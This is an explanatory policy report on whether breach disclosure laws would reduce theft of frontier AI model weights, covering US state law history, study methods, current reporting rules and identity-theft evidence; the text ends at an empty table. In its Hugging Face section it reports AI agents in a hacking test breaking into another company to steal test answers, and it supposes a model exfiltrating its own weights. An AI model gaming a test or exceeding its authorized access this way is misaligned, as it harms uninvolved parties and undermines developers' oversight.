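# Would mandatory breach disclosure improve the security of frontier AI model weights?

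## Setting the question: model weights, disclosure laws and what would count as success

Breach disclosure laws require an organization to report that an intruder has entered its systems and taken something of value. The first ones covered personal data. A shop or hospital that loses its customers' Social Security numbers, for example, must tell those customers and, in many places, a public official. Several US states and the European Union now similarly require companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence to report serious incidents, and some of these rules cover the theft of an AI model. Supporters expect the prospect of exposure to push developers to improve their security, while skeptics expect mostly legal expense. The longest record relevant to this dispute comes from the personal-data laws, which economists have studied for nearly two decades.

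### Model weights and their theft

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would take them as a file. Running the model means putting an input through a long chain of arithmetic that uses those numbers. The program that does the arithmetic is short compared with the weights, which hold everything the model learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer.

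Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, according to the research organization RAND (2024). RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to guard than the weights, and a thief might work it out from their structure anyway. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), bypasses the underlying research as well. The defender does have one physical advantage, because frontier weights run to terabytes and a file that size is easier to spot on its way out than a design idea in an engineer's head.

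A theft is also permanent. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, update the safeguards and cut off an abuser. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The developer can't cancel a stolen file the way a bank cancels a leaked card number. The closest precedent is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Copies of those spread quickly and irreversibly, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and users have already retrained thousands of them to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the risks from stolen weights in the same class, potentially without any of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation or customers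 to protect.

Much of that damage would fall on people outside the company, a loss economists call an externality. Because the developer doesn't bear that loss, it will tend to spend less on preventing theft than the public would want. A disclosure duty is one way to make the developer bear some of it.

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a non-public model's weights out of its developer's control. This definition excludes distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs to imitate it, without copying its weights. US agencies accuse six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The definition also excludes stolen know-how. Weights can sit on a few secured servers, whereas research ideas are scattered across code, documents, conversations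 and people's memories (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

Confirmed cases are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked and could not be recovered, citing models from Meta and Mistral; the Safety Report lists leakage separately from theft. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for its customers, announced that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company noticed misuse of internal credentials on October 6 and began telling customers the next day, saying at first that it had detected no unauthorized access to their models or datasets. Intruders got in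 again on October 24 through a security incident at a cloud supplier. The company disclosed the access to weights on November 10, five weeks after the first discovery. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. Several laws define such models by the computing power used in training. Part of a model's weights is also not a usable copy, so a law would have to specify whether access to partial weights counts.

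### Fifty states in fifteen years

Luck played a large part in the origin of breach notification law. In *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2009), Joseph Simitian recalls that in 2002, as a first-term member of the California State Assembly, he added breach notice to an online privacy bill at the last minute, on the understanding that he could trade it away later. The bill left the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed. That April, hackers had broken into a state database with payroll details of about 265,000 state workers, including all 120 members of the legislature. The state discovered the intrusion on May 7 and told the workers on May 21. Two identical breach bills then passed with almost no opposition.

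The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) took effect on July 1, 2003. It covers businesses and state agencies that hold computerized personal information about Californians, meaning a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number or an account number with its access code. The duty to notify is triggered when an unauthorized person acquires unencrypted data or the holder reasonably believes that one has. The holder must then notify each affected resident "without unreasonable delay", though police can ask for more time. If notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the holder can instead use email, its own website and major state media. Injured customers can sue. Simitian counted the exemption for encrypted data among the concessions to industry, but it also gave companies a concrete reason to encrypt.

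Other states passed breach notification laws after ChoicePoint, a large data broker, disclosed in February 2005 that it had sold personal data on about 145,000 people to impostors posing as business owners. According to *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009), the case put the subject on Congress's agenda, but it was state legislatures that acted. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) dates ten states' laws to 2005 and fourteen more to 2006. South Dakota and then Alabama were the last states to enact one, in the spring of 2018 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law*, 2018).

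The laws share a template but differ on when a company must report a breach and how quickly. In Vaaler and Greenwood's tabulation of the 51 laws (the states plus the District of Columbia), 33 apply when someone acquires the data, 14 when someone merely gains access to it, and four only on misuse or a risk of misuse. Thirty excuse a company whose breach poses no harm to residents. An intrusion like the one at Fireworks could therefore require a company to report in one state but not in another. Alabama allows 45 days and requires notice to the attorney general when more than 1,000 residents are affected, while South Dakota allows 60 days and sets the threshold at 250, according to Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*.

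### Why disclose, and to whom

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti trace the case for these laws to the phrases "sunlight as a disinfectant" and "right to know".

The older argument for disclosure is that companies improve when their failures are made public. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," the American lawyer Louis Brandeis wrote in *Other People's Money* in 1913, with bankers in mind. Applied to breaches, the argument relies on fear. A company that must admit a breach may lose customers, see its share price dip and attract regulators. Other companies see this and improve their security before anyone breaks in. This works only if disclosure hurts the company, so it fails if customers don't care or a good press office explains the breach away. But if disclosure hurts a great deal, a company has a strong reason to decide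 that an ambiguous incident is not a breach.

The right to know helps people after a theft, even if the company doesn't improve its security. A person who learns that a thief has their Social Security number can close accounts, alert the bank or freeze their credit report. Simitian wrote in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that "to be unaware is to be vulnerable". He called informing people the core purpose of the California law and hoped the law would also work through "shame and cost". Schwartz and Janger (2007), in *Notification of Data Security Breaches*, thought existing laws relied too heavily on shame. They proposed a central agent that would scrutinize companies' decisions about notice and automatically start protective steps on consumers' behalf.

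Which rationale a disclosure law serves depends heavily on who receives the report. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, distinguish between notifying a government body, the people whose data was stolen, and the public. Public disclosure produces the shame that the sunlight rationale relies on. Notifying the people affected lets them protect themselves, though news of a small breach may never reach the press. A confidential report to a government does neither directly, but it gives officials facts they can use to investigate, warn other likely targets or notice a pattern. It also reduces a company's motive for hiding the incident.

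The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses two of these channels. A company must report an ordinary breach to the authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the breach probably poses a high risk to them. Verstraete and Zarsky argue that no single design serves every purpose. A rule meant to deter needs wide publicity but can have a slow deadline, because the embarrassment comes sooner or later. A rule meant to limit the damage needs speed, and may work best with anonymous reports. "Mandatory disclosure" can thus mean quite different policies.

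### Difference-in-differences

Comparing identity theft before and after a law is not enough to show whether the law worked, because identity theft rises and falls for many other reasons. Economists mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same period in places that did not.

Take some invented numbers. In the states that adopt a law, complaints of identity theft go from 100 to 110 per 100,000 residents. In the states without one they go from 80 to 100. The estimate is

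(110 − 100) − (100 − 80) = 10 − 20 = −10,

or ten fewer complaints per 100,000 than the adopting states would otherwise have had. Someone who looked only at those states would have seen a rise and perhaps blamed the law. The estimate rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly, namely that without the law the adopting states would also have gone up by 20. Had they grown by the same percentage as the others instead, they would have reached 125, and the law would deserve credit for 15.

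This method suits the state laws well because states adopted them at different times, so for years some states had a law and others did not. Vaaler and Greenwood use a version that gives each state and each year its own baseline. Three features of these laws still cause problems for the method.

Public breach counts can be a misleading measure of success because many companies keep quiet about breaches before a law requires disclosure. Suppose 20 companies in a state suffer a breach each year and five admit it. If a law cuts breaches to 16 and 12 of those are disclosed, breaches fall by a fifth while the public count more than doubles. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft complaints instead of breach counts.

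Another problem is spillover between states. The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives, not where the company is based, so an Oregon retailer with Californian customers has to notify them under California's law. Once it has done so, keeping the news from everyone else is awkward. States without a law therefore received some of the benefit, which narrows the measured gap between states with and without laws and biases the estimate toward zero.

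Studies also seem to disagree about when states adopted their laws. Vaaler and Greenwood date Florida's law to 2014 and Connecticut's to 2012, but Romanosky and colleagues, whose data end in 2009, already quote the maximum penalties in both states. A wrong date can put a state in the wrong group, which blurs the comparison further.

### Two answers to test

One view is that requiring AI developers to disclose breaches would measurably reduce weight theft, because developers would buy better protection to avoid the consequences of exposure. The rival view is that a duty to disclose would mainly shift liability, changing who pays lawyers and who can sue whom, while leaving the weights about as exposed as before. This view stems from an old complaint about breach notices. Cate wrote in *Information Security Breaches* that notices "only respond to breaches, not prevent them," and that they move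 the burden from the responsible party to the victim. Winn (2009), writing six years after California's disclosure law took effect, thought it unclear whether such laws affected the total number of breaches.

Success here means fewer thefts of model weights. More reports or bigger compliance budgets would not show it. A confidential report might usefully help a government respond to a theft, but the thief would still have the weights.

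The first answer gains support if personal-data breach laws reduced harm by leading companies to spend money on controls that would stop a capable intruder, and if AI developers could expect a theft to come to light. It loses support if the gains came from consumers freezing their credit, because no similar step protects model weights once they are copied. The second answer gains support if the spending went to notices, legal review and insurance, or if companies interpret their reporting triggers narrowly or fail to detect thefts. Both answers could be true if disclosure brought a small gain in security at a high legal cost. Finding no visible change would settle little, because there are so few frontier developers and known thefts that even a useful law might not produce a measurable effect.

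## Checking what AI developers must report today if weights are stolen

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the developer finds out on Thursday, April 1. The theft has hurt nobody so far, and the developer doesn't know who has the file. The example is set in 2027 because two of the state laws take effect that January.

No state AI law would require the developer to report the theft to anyone. European rules would require a report within five days if the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A company listed on a US stock exchange might have to tell its shareholders. Two bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require a confidential report to the Department of Commerce, with fines that increase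 daily. For both bills, the table shows what would apply if Congress had passed them and the department's reporting system were running.

| Regime | Report due? | To whom | Latest date | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No | None | None | None |
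| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Yes for signatories, doubtful for others | European AI Office | April 6 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SEC rule on cyber incidents (in force at the end of 2025) | Only if the company is listed and the theft is material | The public | April 7, if the company judges the theft material on April 1 | No fixed sum |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Department of Commerce | April 4 | $1 million per violation per day |
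| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, if the department has designated the model | Department of Commerce | April 8 | $2 million per violation per day |

### State laws that wait for an injury

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to report any "critical safety incident" if they have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute's short list of such incidents includes unauthorized access to a model's weights and exfiltration, meaning the removal of the weights from the developer's systems, but only if the access or exfiltration "results in death or bodily injury". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reads the statute the same way in its summary of reportable incidents.

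New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). The March 1 theft is therefore not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, and no reporting deadline starts.

Another item on the list, harm from a "catastrophic risk", doesn't cover a person stealing the weights. The term covers a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in property loss, or that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A frontier model could conceivably be worth a billion dollars, but the loss has to come from something the model itself does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A model that copied its own weights out of the company might therefore qualify, if the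 loss were large enough.

The reporting rules change if someone is later injured because of the theft. In California, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the danger is imminent, according to Brookings. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and developers report to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

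None of this applies until the developer connects the injury to the theft. Suppose the thief uses the stolen model to write malicious software, which shuts down a hospital's computers in October, and a patient dies. Investigators would have to work out that an AI model wrote the code, and then that it was this particular model. The code itself would not contain that information. The developer may never discover that it has had a critical safety incident, in which case the 15 days never begin.

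New York's legislature passed a wider rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report a theft of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of mass harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amendments replaced that reporting condition with California's. New York kept its shorter deadline, which is a fifth of California's, but a theft of weights will seldom meet the definition of a reportable event.

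Other duties could apply after a theft without requiring the developer to disclose it. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its cybersecurity for unreleased weights, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A theft might be good evidence that the developer did so, but the developer has no duty to supply that evidence. If the intruder also took customer records, those customers would get a breach notice, but it would not have to mention the model.

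Even a report that falls within the definition would not publicly embarrass the developer. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized annual summaries, beginning in 2027. These laws therefore won't achieve much through the public shame that Simitian hoped for.

### How the triggers worked in the Hugging Face incident

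A July 2026 incident is hard to classify under California's definition. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model had sought the test answers, which Hugging Face held. As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so.

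The same statutory definition determined whether OpenAI had to report this incident, although its weights weren't stolen. California's law was the only one of the three in force at the time, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that it arguably didn't require OpenAI to report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind the break-in didn't cause, which leaves only deception by a model. To qualify, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

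On one reading, they do. The models got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks much like cheating the developer. The test was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled setting, so it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight, so such an attack on an uninvolved company could reasonably count as demonstrating that the risk had increased. On this reading, OpenAI owed California a report, and if the 15 days ran from its announcement on July 21, the report was due by August 5.

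Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries, which they see as far from mass casualties. Nearly any gain in a model's capability raises the possible consequences of its actions, so the condition would exclude almost nothing if such a gain were enough to meet it. It is also uncertain whether the incident involved deception. The models may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and the public accounts don't establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

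A lawyer at OpenAI could have defended either answer. The two analysts object more generally that the law requires a company to settle contested facts before it reports, when the point of a report is to bring those facts out. A company has to establish that a model was deceptive before it reports the deception. The objection is stronger for stolen weights, because the developer has to establish what the thief did with them and is badly placed to know. The analysts want theft of a model to be reportable even when it has harmed nobody.

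Even under a favorable reading of the law, California wouldn't have learned much. By their account, the existing laws require little more than the date of the event and a short summary. OpenAI had already voluntarily disclosed at least that much, without saying how long it took to notice the break-in, whether its own monitoring caught it, or how quickly it warned Hugging Face.

### Europe's five-day deadline

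The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to harms that include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Because the definition requires harm, the March theft probably isn't a serious incident under the Act's wording either.

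The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they are meeting the Act's requirements. Its chapter on safety and security sets reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of incident, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for some other harms. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes exfiltration of a model's weights, after becoming aware that their model was involved. The developer in the example would have until April 6, because the month in which it noticed nothing doesn't count against the deadline.

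OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has to comply with the Act, though it can argue that the Act doesn't cover a theft without victims. Enforcement of the five-day rule is uncertain even against signatories. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer for violating the Act, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it can't fine a company merely for breaking a promise in the Code. To fine a signatory that hid a harmless theft, the Commission would have to show that the Act itself required a report, or that the developer had neglected its separate duty to protect the model adequately.

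Still, the potential fines are far larger than California's. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. In addition to a date and a summary, the Code requires signatories to describe the chain of events, how they responded and, if known, the root cause.

European officials could thus learn of a theft from a California company even if California officials had no right to be told. The Commission could pass the information back, since Article 78 of the Act lets it share confidential material with foreign governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena point this out and recommend that the United States make use of it.

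### Listed companies and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, adopted a rule in July 2023 that requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, and must file a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it is. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The Attorney General can delay the filing if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which could easily be the case if a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights.

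The SEC's rule covers any unauthorized event on a company's systems that jeopardizes the information there, so it can apply to stolen weights even if no one is injured. However, it was written for investors, and an incident is material when a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. That is hard to judge for weights. Training Gemini Ultra reportedly cost less than a thousandth of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in during 2024, so Alphabet could decide that losing one model matters little to its shareholders. But the SEC also expects companies to consider effects beyond the immediate cost, and Alphabet could decide that losing a technical lead or customers' trust matters a good deal. Danger to the public counts only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, so the test mostly leaves out the harm to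 others that makes weight theft a public concern.

If the company judged the theft material on the day it found out, it would have to file by April 7. A few days of analysis would make the deadline later. The rule sets no fixed fine, so the SEC would have to bring an ordinary enforcement case, and penalties in those cases have tended to be small for companies this large. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the effect of earlier intrusions. The rule does not apply to privately held developers with no registered securities.

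In May 2025 five banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind the requirement, arguing among other things that early publicity helps criminals and interferes with confidential reporting to the government. The SEC had not granted the petition by the end of 2025, and the requirement was still in force. It is the only duty in the table that would make a theft public, so its repeal would matter if exposure improves security.

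### Bills that drop the injury requirement

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) keeps the states' term, "critical safety incident," but drops its main condition, that someone be hurt. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modification of them or their exfiltration would each qualify. The sponsors evidently intended this, since a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Massachusetts Democrat who introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, repeats the definition without mentioning injury.

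The developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In the example, if the April 1 evidence is enough to support a reasonable belief that the weights were stolen, the report would be due on April 4, a Sunday. It would go through a confidential channel to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it is connected with internal use of the model, and anything else that later regulations require. The developer would also have to report an incident to law enforcement within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

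State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports sent to the Commerce Department, and from January 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President an annual summary without names. The attorneys general could also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of delay counts as another violation, so a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The bill requires large developers to follow a published framework that covers the security of their weights, and its reporting section doesn't limit the use of an incident report as evidence that a developer failed to follow it. A company that promptly reports a theft might therefore help prove a different violation.

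The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days to report from when they know or reasonably believe that something reportable has happened. In the example, the deadline would be April 8. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill on reporting dangerous capabilities, evidently this one, that was introduced on June 25, 2026. Moran's bill would also direct the Commerce Secretary to require faster reports when the activity presents an "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". A stolen model that nobody can recall arguably presents an ongoing risk, so the practical deadline may be shorter than a week.

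The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a wider range of events. Developers would have to report an attempted theft if they judge that it had a credible prospect of success. They would also have to report near misses, meaning events that were likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but were prevented only by luck or an outsider. If the developer's own safeguards prevented the event, it isn't a near miss, but a serious attempt to steal the weights could still count as an attempted theft.

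Fines under Moran's bill can reach $2 million per violation per day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, but the bill is much more lenient with companies that do report. Nobody could obtain the report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence against the developer in court. Governments couldn't use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for the theft if someone could prove the case from independent information. The report would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. These protections remove much of the legal risk of reporting, and with it some of the pressure to improve that a report might otherwise put on a company.

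The two bills define weights differently, which matters for a partial theft like the one at Fireworks. The FRONTIER Act defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter of a frontier model, so copying part of the file would seem to count as stealing weights. Moran's bill requires parameters "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of the model. Under that definition, a thief who copied half the parameters might not have taken "model weights", though the developer would probably still have to report a credible attempt to take the rest. Both bills apply to the company that develops or modifies a model, so neither would have put a duty on Fireworks as a host for its customers' models, even if the theft happened on its servers.

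The bills also differ on which models they cover. The FRONTIER Act uses the 10^26 threshold, and its reporting duty has no minimum revenue, so it would cover a young company with many chips and no product yet. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithm and hardware efficiency when setting the threshold, but those improvements reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. A very capable model trained below the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress amended it. Moran's bill gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set thresholds by capability or other measures, which is more flexible but leaves it uncertain which models will be covered.

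In the example, neither bill would count the month before the developer learned of the theft against it, because the clock starts only when the company has grounds to believe that a theft took place. Revisions to the FRONTIER Act that Trahan proposed on November 19, 2026 would add constructive knowledge, so the clock could start when the company should have known. If an alarm went off on March 3 and nobody looked at it, a regulator could argue that the 72 hours began then. On that reading, by April 1 the developer would be more than three weeks late and exposed to a penalty of up to $26 million. Such a rule could affect companies' willingness to monitor their own systems. The revisions would also add near misses to the act, bringing it closer to Moran's bill.

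None of this was law at the start of December 2026. In early September, the legislation tracker LegiScan still listed H.R. 9925 as referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, its status since July 23. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, publicly urged House leaders to act immediately. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor. Both bills also give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up the necessary systems, so a law passed early in 2027 would probably come too late for a theft that spring.

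On November 19, Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require incident reporting, impose civil penalties, give the government emergency authority to stop a dangerous model, and let states adopt stricter rules. The announcement includes no reporting trigger or deadline for stolen weights. The sponsors had not yet introduced the bill and were still asking experts for comments.

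## Reading the evidence on identity theft and breach counts

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short to measure its effect on weight theft. Personal-data breach laws go back more than twenty years, and researchers have studied whether they reduce identity theft and breaches at companies. Most estimates for identity theft range from no change to a fall of about 10%. Researchers disagree about whether the laws affected the number of breaches, largely because each team counted something different.

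### Why reported breaches can rise while real ones fall

A disclosure law that reduces breaches can still raise the public count, because it makes companies disclose more of them. If actual breaches fall from 10 to 8 while the share made public rises from 30% to 60%, the public count rises from 3 to 4.8.

A flat count of recorded breaches is just as hard to interpret. If thefts fall from 10 to 8 while the share made public rises from 30% to 37.5%, the count stays at 3. A researcher who finds no change therefore can't tell whether the law did nothing or prevented a fifth of all thefts and made a larger share of the rest public. Knowing the public share would distinguish these cases, but nobody has a count of the breaches that companies kept secret.

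Some direct evidence of this problem comes from a 2017 working paper by Bernold Nieuwesteeg, which Vaaler and Greenwood summarize. He found that the laws significantly increased the number of breach notifications between 2005 and 2012, but that the overall rate of notification stayed extremely low. When companies report so few of their breaches, a modest increase in reporting can hide a real improvement in security.

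### Identity theft complaints, 2002 to 2009

Romanosky and colleagues counted victims instead of breaches, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which collects them the same way from every state. They got monthly figures through a freedom of information request and added them up into half-years, giving 800 observations (50 states over 16 half-years).

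Few victims of identity theft complain to the FTC. Consumers filed about 248,000 complaints in 2005, when a Javelin Research survey estimated 8.9 million victims, so roughly one victim in 36 complained. Those who complain also tend to have more serious cases. Misuse of an existing credit card, a less serious form of the crime, affected about 45% of the victims in a government survey but only 11 or 12% of the people who complained to the FTC. These facts don't invalidate the comparison between states as long as victims' willingness to complain changed in the same way across them.

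The regression gave each state and each half-year its own baseline, which removes permanent differences between states and nationwide changes in identity theft. It also controlled for income, unemployment, population, laws on credit freezes and free credit reports, and the number of other fraud complaints, a proxy for identity theft unrelated to breaches. Legislators might have acted because identity theft was climbing in their states, which would confuse cause and effect, but there was no sign of this. States with high rates neither adopted laws earlier nor moved their bills faster, and the time from filing a bill to its taking effect ranged from under three months to 30 months.

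The estimate changed with more years of data. In their 2008 draft, which covered 2002 to 2006, Romanosky and colleagues found almost no effect, with a fall of 0.03 complaints per 100,000 people in each half-year, against an average of 30.4. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 4%. With data through 2009, the same team estimated a fall of 5.7%, with an interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The team's published 2011 article put the fall at 6.1%, according to Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024).

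The two versions conflict less than they seem to. A law was in force in only 14% of the observations in the 2008 draft, compared with 38% in the later version, so the early data had much less power to show an effect. Their intervals overlap between falls of 2% and 4%. The later version also relies more on a regression that uses the logarithm of complaints, which measures percentage changes and fits the data better. When it uses complaints per 100,000 people, as the 2008 draft did, it finds a fall of about 4% that is only marginally significant.

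The later estimate calls for caution. Nearly all of the effect came from the more urban states, and in the others it was under 1% and indistinguishable from zero. When states were left out one at a time, the result weakened most without Alabama, New Mexico or Mississippi. These were three of the five states that still had no law at the end of 2009, and by then the comparison relied heavily on those five.

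The size of the estimate is also puzzling. Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, reasoning that a breach law should not affect thefts from stolen wallets or mailboxes. They can use that reasoning to estimate how many thefts the law prevented, but the 5.7% is still a percentage of all complaints, because the regression included all of them. Breaches cause only some of those thefts. The team cites a study of Secret Service cases in which 26.5% of the thefts with a known source came from companies, and surveys that put the share at 12% and 35%. If breaches account for about a quarter of identity theft, a 5.7% fall overall means that theft resulting from breaches fell by more than 20%. If they account for 12%, it would have had to fall by almost half.

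The estimated effect is large for a notification letter. People who took precautions after a notice may also have protected themselves against other kinds of identity theft, or the true effect may lie toward the lower end of the interval.

Complaint counts may also be biased, because a letter about a breach may lead people to check their accounts, find fraud they would have missed, and report it. In the 2008 draft, complaints were about 4% higher six months after a law took effect, and they also rose as neighboring states adopted laws. The later version used searches for the phrase "identity theft" in two newspapers per state to control for public awareness, and the estimate held up. If any of this bias remains, the laws prevented more identity theft than the estimate shows.

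### Consumers' precautions and companies' security

A fall in identity theft could come from consumers' precautions or from better security at companies, and only better security would help protect model weights. The regression relates the law to complaints without measuring either cause, since no one had state-by-state figures for credit freezes or for the quality of companies' security. So any mix of the two could explain the 5.7% fall in complaints, including one in which companies did nothing.

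Romanosky and colleagues found that identity theft fell by about 3% one year after adoption, with no reliable effect at six or eighteen months. They suggest that consumers took more care for a while and then stopped reading the notices. A fading effect would fit that explanation better than improved security, which would be more likely to last. But the estimate at eighteen months was still a fall of 2.4%, well within the margin of error of the twelve-month estimate, so we can't tell from the data whether the effect faded.

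Consumers may not have done much either. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people whom the data broker ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring. If one notified person in ten had protected themselves perfectly, theft resulting from breaches would have fallen by 10%. That is under 3% of all identity theft and about half of the estimated effect, so companies would have to account for the rest. In another survey, however, 47% of respondents said they had used free or subsidized monitoring, and at that rate consumers could account for the whole estimated effect.

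The method is better at detecting changes in what consumers do than in what companies do. The FTC sorts complaints by the state where the victim lives, and residence also determines who must get a notice. A consumer in Ohio was more likely to get a letter once Ohio had a law, and the comparison can detect any effect of those letters. But if a national bank encrypted its records in 2003 because of California's law, it protected its customers in every state. Complaints would then have fallen everywhere, and the fall would have appeared in the regression as part of the national trend. The state comparisons can therefore detect only security improvements that were larger in states with a law, such as those at a local hospital or a community college.

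### Breach counts, 2005 to 2019

Vaaler and Greenwood studied breach counts using data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit that has gathered reports of breaches since 2005 from state and federal agencies, the press and other trackers. It had collected more than 9,000 by January 2022. They added up the breaches and exposed records in each of the 51 jurisdictions for each of fifteen years, for a total of 765 observations. Their regression was simpler than the one for identity theft, with no controls beyond the baselines for each state and year.

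Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant change in either measure. They also found no significant fall when they looked separately at outside hacks, internal errors, smaller companies, healthcare, and laws that let victims sue. The table gives their main estimates next to those of Romanosky and colleagues. The percentages for Vaaler and Greenwood are converted from their published coefficients and standard errors.

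| Study and period | What it measures | Estimated change after a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
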